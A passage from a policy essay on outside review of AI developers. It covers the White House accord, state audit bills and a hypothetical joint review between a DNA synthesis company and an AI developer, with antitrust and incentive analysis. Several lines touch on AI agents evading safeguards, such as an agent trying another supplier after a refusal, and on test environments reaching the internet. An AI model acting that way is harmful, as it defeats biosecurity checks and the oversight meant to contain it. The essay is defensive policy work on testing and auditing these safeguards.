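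Anthropic had proposed a stricter rule in June. Its plan for federal legislation would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, within six months of the rules taking effect. Anthropic could have followed this rule voluntarily without waiting for Congress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wanted a system to rate and assign evaluators, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days.

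Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the start-up Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That gives the public less reason to treat its findings as an independent judgment, though they may be just as useful to OpenAI's engineers.

### The White House accord and the state bills

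On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and which no court can enforce. The companies promised internal controls and a board committee, and agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", in wording quoted by CNBC.

Because of the word "or", a company could claim to have kept its promise by using either an auditor, who might examine how it decides on releases, or an evaluator, who might only test a model. The company also picks the outsider itself. Still, the accord seems to have had some effect. OpenAI cited it as one of the reasons for its pilots, and a company that made a public promise at the White House will be embarrassed to have no assessor.

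In June, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. State legislators have nevertheless tried to regulate the people who check AI companies. California legislators introduced two bills in 2025. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency. SB 813 originally would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate a defence in some lawsuits. In Illinois, SB 315 addresses audits of AI developers.

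Enrolling auditors would let a state keep track of them, but would not by itself give them access to a company. The legal defence in the original SB 813 would have given developers a strong incentive to seek a certificate. It would also have made a wrongly granted certificate more harmful, since people injured by a badly run developer's model could have found it harder to win compensation.

### Auditors or peers

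Nearly all of these arrangements are third-party audits or close to it. METR, Apollo and Transluce study frontier models but do not sell them, and Accenture is a consultancy. These reviewers have more freedom than most auditors because the industry has few agreed criteria for them to apply. METR, for instance, can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has let it examine. Anthropic has held early discussions with Hugging Face, which is another AI company and has suffered a breach itself, but is not a frontier developer either.

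Reviews would also benefit from including people from other frontier developers. An engineer whose job is to seal off test environments knows which shortcuts people take when a test keeps failing. She could also go home and check her own company's set-up the next day, as INPO's borrowed engineers do, whereas METR can only pass on what is left after redaction. Developers also employ far more people who understand these systems than the evaluators do, which CNBC describes as a handful of small groups.

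The strongest objection to review by a rival is that the reviewer would see too little evidence. Anthropic said its redactions targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and OpenAI is one of those developers. Anthropic would therefore have to withhold most of the evidence that METR found useful from an OpenAI reviewer, who then could not judge whether Anthropic's research was moving dangerously fast. The public might also doubt a rival's favourable report, because both companies would like to avoid stricter regulation. Competition law makes contact between rivals riskier than contact with a non-profit.

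This objection is much weaker for the procedures that failed in the summer. A visitor does not need to know how Anthropic trains its models to check whether a test environment can reach the internet, how quickly the company notices a breach, or whether an engineer on night duty has the authority to stop a test. Security details are also sensitive, but revealing them does less lasting harm than revealing a training method, because the company can fix a weakness that a visitor has seen.

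## Joint review by biotechnology and AI companies: proposals, design and limits

A visitor from outside the AI industry could do many of the same checks. A DNA synthesis company also has to decide which customers to trust, who reads a warning at night and when to call the police, and it seldom competes with an AI developer. The two may even face the same malicious customer. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools in one workflow, from planning an experiment to running it in an automated laboratory. The AI developer might see only the design of a sequence, and the DNA company only the order for it.

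As of late 2026, nobody appears to have announced a standing scheme in which biotechnology and AI companies review each other's procedures, though private arrangements may exist. The best-known public efforts bring people from both industries together to talk, plan research or develop standards, but do not send one company's staff to examine another's procedures.

### Forums and recommendations

NTI started the AIxBio Global Forum ("AIxBio" means the overlap between AI and biology) for AI developers, life scientists, biosecurity experts and government officials. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, the forum aims to build a shared view of the risks and benefits, guide research on reducing the risks, and spread useful tools and practices. Teran, a consultant to NTI, reported that two of the forum's working groups brought together more than 50 experts in autumn 2024,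 including some from major AI companies. One group discussed a standard for recording how someone used an AI tool to design a sequence, which could help a DNA company judge what the customer intended. A participant valued having people from synthesis screening and laboratory automation in the same discussion. A joint review would need much the same people, and they would also have to visit each other's offices.

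NTI compared seven organisations as possible models for the Forum. One was the United Nations agency for civil aviation, which carries out audits. Its standards take about two years to write, which NTI thought was probably too slow for AI. For the short term, NTI preferred the example of the World Economic Forum and IBBIS, which mainly bring people together. The nuclear operators' associations, INPO and WANO, were not among the seven.

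INHR's 20 recommendations of December 2025 are addressed to governments. Some come close to joint review, but none proposes that companies review one another. INHR asks governments to involve AI and biotechnology companies in discussions of future rules, including codes of conduct. It also asks them to develop and share good practice for safety tests that cover AI models together with the robots and other tools they work with. Where competition stops companies from adopting the best safety practices voluntarily, INHR wants governments to consider mandates and incentives, and to weigh public safety against the risk of suppressing innovation. IBBIS, the Council on Strategic Risks and several Chinese institutions endorsed the recommendations, but no frontier AI developer or large maker of synthetic DNA did.

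Other proposals do not call for mutual review either. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) suggested a forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts would share information. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* to members of the Biological Weapons Convention, Cassidy Nelson called for codes of conduct that cover AI engineers as well as laboratory scientists, and Geoffrey Otim wanted common expectations for audits of AI systems that design biological material. Either proposal would give reviewers better criteria, but someone would still have to organise the reviews.

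### A hypothetical review

In this invented review, the two hosts are a DNA synthesis company with a few thousand orders a week and an AI developer that sells biology tools, including an agent that can design a sequence and draft an order for it. They agree to examine how each company stops customers from getting help with a dangerous pathogen, and what its staff do when they suspect someone. They exclude prices, future products and model training.

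Each company sends four people for three days. The DNA company sends a biologist who reviews difficult orders, the manager of its customer checks, a security engineer and someone who has handled a recent incident. The AI developer sends people in the closest equivalent roles. Both companies accept an independent chair, perhaps a retired biosafety officer, who chooses the samples and settles disputes about access.

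These visitors are only partly peers. A DNA company's biologist can't judge how well a developer trained its model to refuse a request, and an AI engineer may not know why a harmless gene triggers an alarm. The review should therefore focus on the problem both companies share, which is finding a few dangerous customers among many legitimate ones without driving the legitimate ones away.

| Subject | The AI developer's team asks the DNA company | The DNA company's team asks the AI developer |
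|---|---|---|
| Customers | Who confirmed that this buyer works where she says, especially if she ordered through a distributor? | Who gets the biology tools with fewer restrictions, and how did staff check them? |
| Warnings | Who reads a flagged order, and how much time do they have? | Does a biologist read a flagged conversation, and how soon at a weekend? |
| Overrides | Can a sales manager release an order that a screener refused? | Can a product manager launch a tool when the biosecurity staff object? |
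| Evasion | Would anyone notice a buyer who split one sequence among several accounts? | If one supplier refuses an order, will the agent try another? |
| New designs | How do staff treat an AI-designed sequence that resembles no known pathogen? | What record of the user's purpose stays with a sequence the tool designs? |
| Incidents | What did staff do after the last order they reported? | What did staff do after they last closed an account for biological misuse? |

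Managers answer the questions first, and then the visitors test the answers. The chair draws 20 flagged orders from the DNA company's full log and 20 flagged conversations from the developer's. An engineer puts the agent in a closed test account, has a dummy supplier refuse an order for a harmless sequence, and watches what the agent does next.

A random sample of 20 records will probably include a common error but miss a rare one. If staff mishandle one flagged order in ten, the chance that the sample contains no mishandled orders is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they mishandle one in a hundred, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At that rate, the visitors would need roughly 300 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mishandled order. They probably can't read that many in three days, so the report should state the sample size.

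On the last afternoon, both teams work through an invented case. The AI developer closes the account of a user who kept asking how to make a virus more transmissible. A week later, the same person orders a fragment of a related virus from the DNA company, using a university address. The teams consider whether the DNA company could know about the closed account. Privacy law and the developer's promises to customers may prevent it from sharing the person's name. The companies might agree to report such people to the same police unit, or to warn each other about a method without identifying anyone. A review within one industry could easily miss this gap in communication, so the exercise is the best reason to hold a joint review.

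DNA companies and AI developers could also compare how they check customers. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* reports that Sentinel Bio, the fund paying for an auditable standard for customer checks at DNA companies, has helped start BioTrust, a company that builds customer checks for AI developers. Staff at DNA companies who check whether a customer's laboratory exists could tell AI developers which documents people forge.

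The companies keep four things confidential: customers' names, sequences that passed screening by mistake, the exact settings of the filters, and the wording of successful jailbreaks. They publish the review's scope and dates, the reviewers' employers, and the number of records examined. They also publish the number of serious and minor findings, each host's response, and a list of what the reviewers asked for and did not get. The boards of both companies receive the full report. The chair may correct facts after hearing from the host, but the host may not edit the conclusions.

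Suppose the visitors find that six of the 20 flagged orders have no record of who approved them. The DNA company changes its software so that staff cannot ship an order until they enter a name and a reason. Six months later the chair returns with one reviewer, draws 20 new orders and finds an entry for every one. If 15 of the reasons are just "known customer", the finding stays open, because staff now fill in the form but probably judge orders no better than before.

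### Secrets, hazards and written warnings

Trade secrets are less of a problem in joint review than in review between two AI developers, because a DNA company can do little with a training method. But a DNA company's orders reveal what its customers are researching, and an AI developer may be working with those customers' competitors or designing drugs itself. The chair could replace customers' names with codes and let reviewers read the records only on the host's computers. If a reviewer needs a name to test an identity check, the host could ask that customer's permission or use an order from its own research staff.

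Hazardous information is harder to handle, because the most useful finding may explain how to evade a safeguard. NTI expects this difficulty even in its Forum, where details of safeguards could be both commercially valuable and helpful to an attacker. In a joint review, the visitors should tell the host about such a finding in person and leave the details out of the shared report. They should also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences. INHR similarly recommends that governments work with companies on safe proxy experiments, if needed, and avoid laboratory tests that would create something dangerous to prove that a risk is real.

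Concerns about liability came up when OpenAI and Anthropic discussed further tests of each other's models. If reviewers write that night staff ignore warnings, and someone later misuses the product during a night shift, a lawyer for the victims will want to use that finding as evidence. A company could ask its lawyers to commission the review, hoping that a court would treat the report as privileged legal advice. But sharing the report with another company could weaken that claim, and a report written for lawyers may be of little use to engineers.

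Most American states restrict the use of hospitals' peer reviews of doctors in malpractice suits, and a 2005 federal law protects certain reports about patient safety. Patients can still use the original medical records. Legislators could similarly protect reviewers' opinions in joint reviews while leaving logs and emails available to courts. They might also withdraw the protection if a company ignored a serious finding past an agreed deadline, so that the law does not protect a company that knew about a danger and did nothing.

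### Reviews across borders

A review between an American developer and a Chinese DNA company would also face export controls. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. Governments may also object that a visitor could learn how a company detects spies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to agreements on slowing AI development, lists export controls, trade secrets and the allocation of liability among the legal risks for companies that cooperate.

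Companies could avoid most of this by pairing up within each country and using the same questions. An American pair and a Chinese pair would compare only their general lessons, such as how often staff skipped an identity check. The comparison would depend on trust, because neither pair could verify the other's figures. INHR's dialogue suggests that American and Chinese experts can agree on principles, and its recommendations include international sharing of information about threats. Opening order logs to companies from the other country would go much further than either.

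Nelson has suggested a different exercise for the Biological Weapons Convention, in which states would use AI, public information and trade data to look for simulated violations without a physical inspection. This would avoid visa and secrecy problems, but it would miss nearly everything the hypothetical review covers, since trade data can't show whether a sales manager overrules a screener.

### What competition law allows

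Antitrust (competition) law restricts what rivals may agree on or tell each other. In 2026 Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on changing antitrust policy so that AI companies can address biological risks. The July newsletter that reported this gave no details of her proposals. She may have been responding to a joint inquiry by the FTC and the Justice Department, the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. The agencies announced the inquiry in February and accepted comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026).

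The agencies had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, quotes their explanation that the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. A company planning a review in 2026 therefore had to work without the guidelines. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said clearer antitrust rules would help settle whether and how AI companies can collaborate on safety standards.

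Most of the public argument since then has been about a much riskier kind of cooperation. In a September essay that also called for slower AI development, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few large companies write the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

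Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety cooperation to sharing technical information about cyber threats, which the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 policy statement was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. Exchanges about a model's vulnerabilities, malicious users, incidents and defences can be similar. Discussions of release dates, investment in training or the pace of progress carry more antitrust risk, because they could help rivals limit what they produce. Joint review does not require anyone to slow down. A DNA company and an AI developer that discuss night shifts and identity checks run less risk, and they usually aren't rivals, which is one of the better arguments for pairing companies from different industries.

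The risk returns if many companies join, because information can travel between two AI developers through a DNA company that reviews both. In July 2026, for example, a federal appeals court revived a suit accusing casino hotels in Atlantic City of fixing room rates through shared software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The court thought it plausible that the hotels had reached an unlawful agreement by giving the same supplier their current, private data on prices and occupancy. A joint scheme should therefore keep commercial data out of the review and use different reviewers for companies that compete.

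The companies would also have to be careful with penalties. If all the large AI developers agreed to connect their agents only to DNA companies that had passed a review, an excluded company could complain of a boycott. It is safer for each developer to make that decision alone. The scheme should also let newcomers join on the same terms as its founders.

Companies that want more certainty could describe a planned scheme to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said in September that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*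 describes companies that instead asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One said that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another cited *Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public. An agreement that suppresses competition may therefore be illegal even if there is a good safety reason for it.

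*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. A statute could protect companies more firmly than a letter, which describes only the department's own intentions. State attorneys general also watch how competitors share information, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. Private customers can sue too, as AI subscribers have already done over the alleged agreement to slow development. For one DNA company and one AI developer, though, a short list of forbidden subjects and a lawyer at the planning meeting may well be enough.

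### Which companies would volunteer

Companies will not join even a lawful, well-designed review if it costs them more than they gain. A strong firm already has good procedures, so it learns little and has little to hide. A weak firm learns much more, but a leaked report could cost it customers or bring a lawsuit. The following figures are invented and in millions of dollars, and the figure for disclosure is an average weighted by the likelihood of a leak.

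| | Strong firm | Weak firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what it learns | +1 | +3 |
| Staff time | −1 | −1 |
| Expected loss from disclosure | −0.5 | −4 |
| **Result without a reward** | **−0.5** | **−2** |
| Result with an outside reward of 1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Result with an outside reward of 2.5 | +2 | +0.5 |

Neither firm joins without an incentive. A reward above 0.5 brings in the strong firm, but the weak firm needs more than 2. With a reward of 1, the scheme would review only the strong firm, which needs review least, and the scheme's published results would look excellent. A reward of 2.5 brings in both firms, although it gives the strong firm far more than it needs to join. A penalty of 2.5 for staying out would have the same effect on their decisions.

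The result changes if a firm gets the reward only when it passes. In the first section's invented example, reviewers passed 40% of inadequate hosts when the host chose the sample. A weak firm would then expect 40% of 2.5, or 1, which leaves it at −1, so it stays away. If the reviewers choose the sample and pass only 10% of inadequate hosts, it expects 0.25 and has even less reason to join. Whoever pays should therefore reward companies for admitting reviewers and correcting the problems they find, and hold back part of the money until the follow-up visit so that a weak firm can't collect all of it without changing anything.

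Stricter confidentiality could replace some of the reward. If it halved the expected loss from disclosure, the strong firm would be at −0.25 and the weak firm at zero, and a reward of 0.5 would attract both. But customers can't reward a company for a review they don't know about. INPO avoids this problem by keeping its evaluations from the public but letting an insurer read them.

Buyers can also learn from a firm's refusal to join. If they believed these figures and knew that a reward of 1 was available, they would conclude that any firm outside the scheme was weak. Losing their trust would cost a weak firm money and might push it to join. But a good firm may refuse because it is short of staff or has a cautious lawyer, so buyers should ask why a firm refused before concluding that it is weak.

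### Who could supply the reward

Insurers could reward companies that do well in review, because a careful company should cost them less. INPO's members already have this incentive, since their evaluation results affect their premiums. In other industries, the discounts may be too small to matter. A 10% discount saves $2.5 million for a company that pays $25 million a year, but a small DNA company probably pays far less. Insurers also have little experience with AI-assisted biological attacks to help them set a price, and the losses from a pandemic could exceed anything they could pay. They may exclude those losses from the policy, in which case they have no reason to care about the review.

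Large customers could offer more. A drug company may buy both synthetic DNA and AI tools, and a contract that brings a supplier $2.5 million in profit would cover the whole reward in the example. Drug companies already require audits of their other suppliers. AI developers could have similar influence if their agents begin to order DNA, because each developer would decide which suppliers its agent can use. But a company that sells mainly to small laboratories may have no customer big enough to make demands.

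Investors can influence start-ups before those companies have many customers or a regulator. INHR recommends that governments encourage investors to provide biosecurity and safety training to AI start-ups as a condition of funding. An investor could also require a joint review before the second round of funding, when a start-up has procedures to examine and still needs the money. But investors also want fast growth, and an investor who insists on a review may lose the deal to one who doesn't.

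Regulators can reward a joint review without paying for it. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits of AI developers from 2028, according to a summary of an article by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. A state could let auditors reuse evidence from a joint review, which would save the company staff time. The auditors should still take their own samples. They would need the records more than the peer reviewers' private opinions, so staff could still talk fairly openly to the reviewers.

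The federal government has offered less. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department told companies that it expects rigorous internal controls on their use of AI that quickly detect and fix problems, but added that it would not act as a "general regulator" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A company under investigation might point to a joint review as evidence that it looked for problems and corrected them. This benefit is uncertain and comes only after something has gone wrong, so few companies would value it at $2.5 million in advance.

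Governments could fund the first few reviews through grants, as the European Union did for some of the exercises under the weapons treaty. The grants would remove the staff cost but not the weak firm's fear of disclosure. In the example, a grant of 1 has the same effect as any other reward of 1, and the weak firm still does not take part.

### Does voluntary review delay a law or prepare one?

Critics fear that voluntary schemes reduce the pressure on legislators to act. Lobbyists will tell legislators that companies already review one another, and legislators may then turn to more urgent matters. Regulators can also do less themselves, as the American nuclear regulator did in 1982 when it left some of its examinations of plant management to INPO. Under Responsible Care, chemical companies could point to a code for years before anyone outside checked whether they followed it.

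Supporters answer that writing a workable law takes practical knowledge that legislators rarely have. After 20 joint reviews, the reviewers would know which records a DNA company can realistically keep and how long an identity check takes. Some could later work as inspectors. Companies that have already paid for good procedures also have a reason to want competitors to bear the same expense. According to Fortune, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, two makers of synthetic DNA, signed the June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

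People can cite the history of DNA screening to argue that industry standards help bring about legislation or that they delay it. The industry's common protocol gave Congress something to write into a bill, but 17 years later Congress still had not passed one. Nobody can know whether it would have acted sooner without the protocol. Few people outside the field were paying attention for much of that time, and legislators can neglect a problem even when industry has done nothing about it.

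The Justice Department's December memo is just as ambiguous. In explaining what internal controls the department expects, it refers to the White House accord that AI companies had signed in September, so a voluntary promise is now part of official guidance for companies facing prosecutors. But the administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, and proposals in Congress for compulsory independent audits have not become law.

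The risk of delay seems greatest when a scheme publishes only its successes. INHR sensibly recommends considering mandates where competition blocks voluntary adoption, but a government can act on this only if it knows how many companies have refused. The organisers of a joint scheme should publish which companies they invited, which declined, and how many serious findings remain open after six months. They can do this without revealing trade secrets or dangerous sequences.

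Before the first visit, a government could also announce that it will make reviews or audits compulsory unless companies responsible for a certain share of DNA orders take part within two years. The share is difficult to choose because careless suppliers may be the last to join, like the weak firm in the example above. Even with a target of 80%, the companies filling the other 20% of orders could include most of the careless suppliers.
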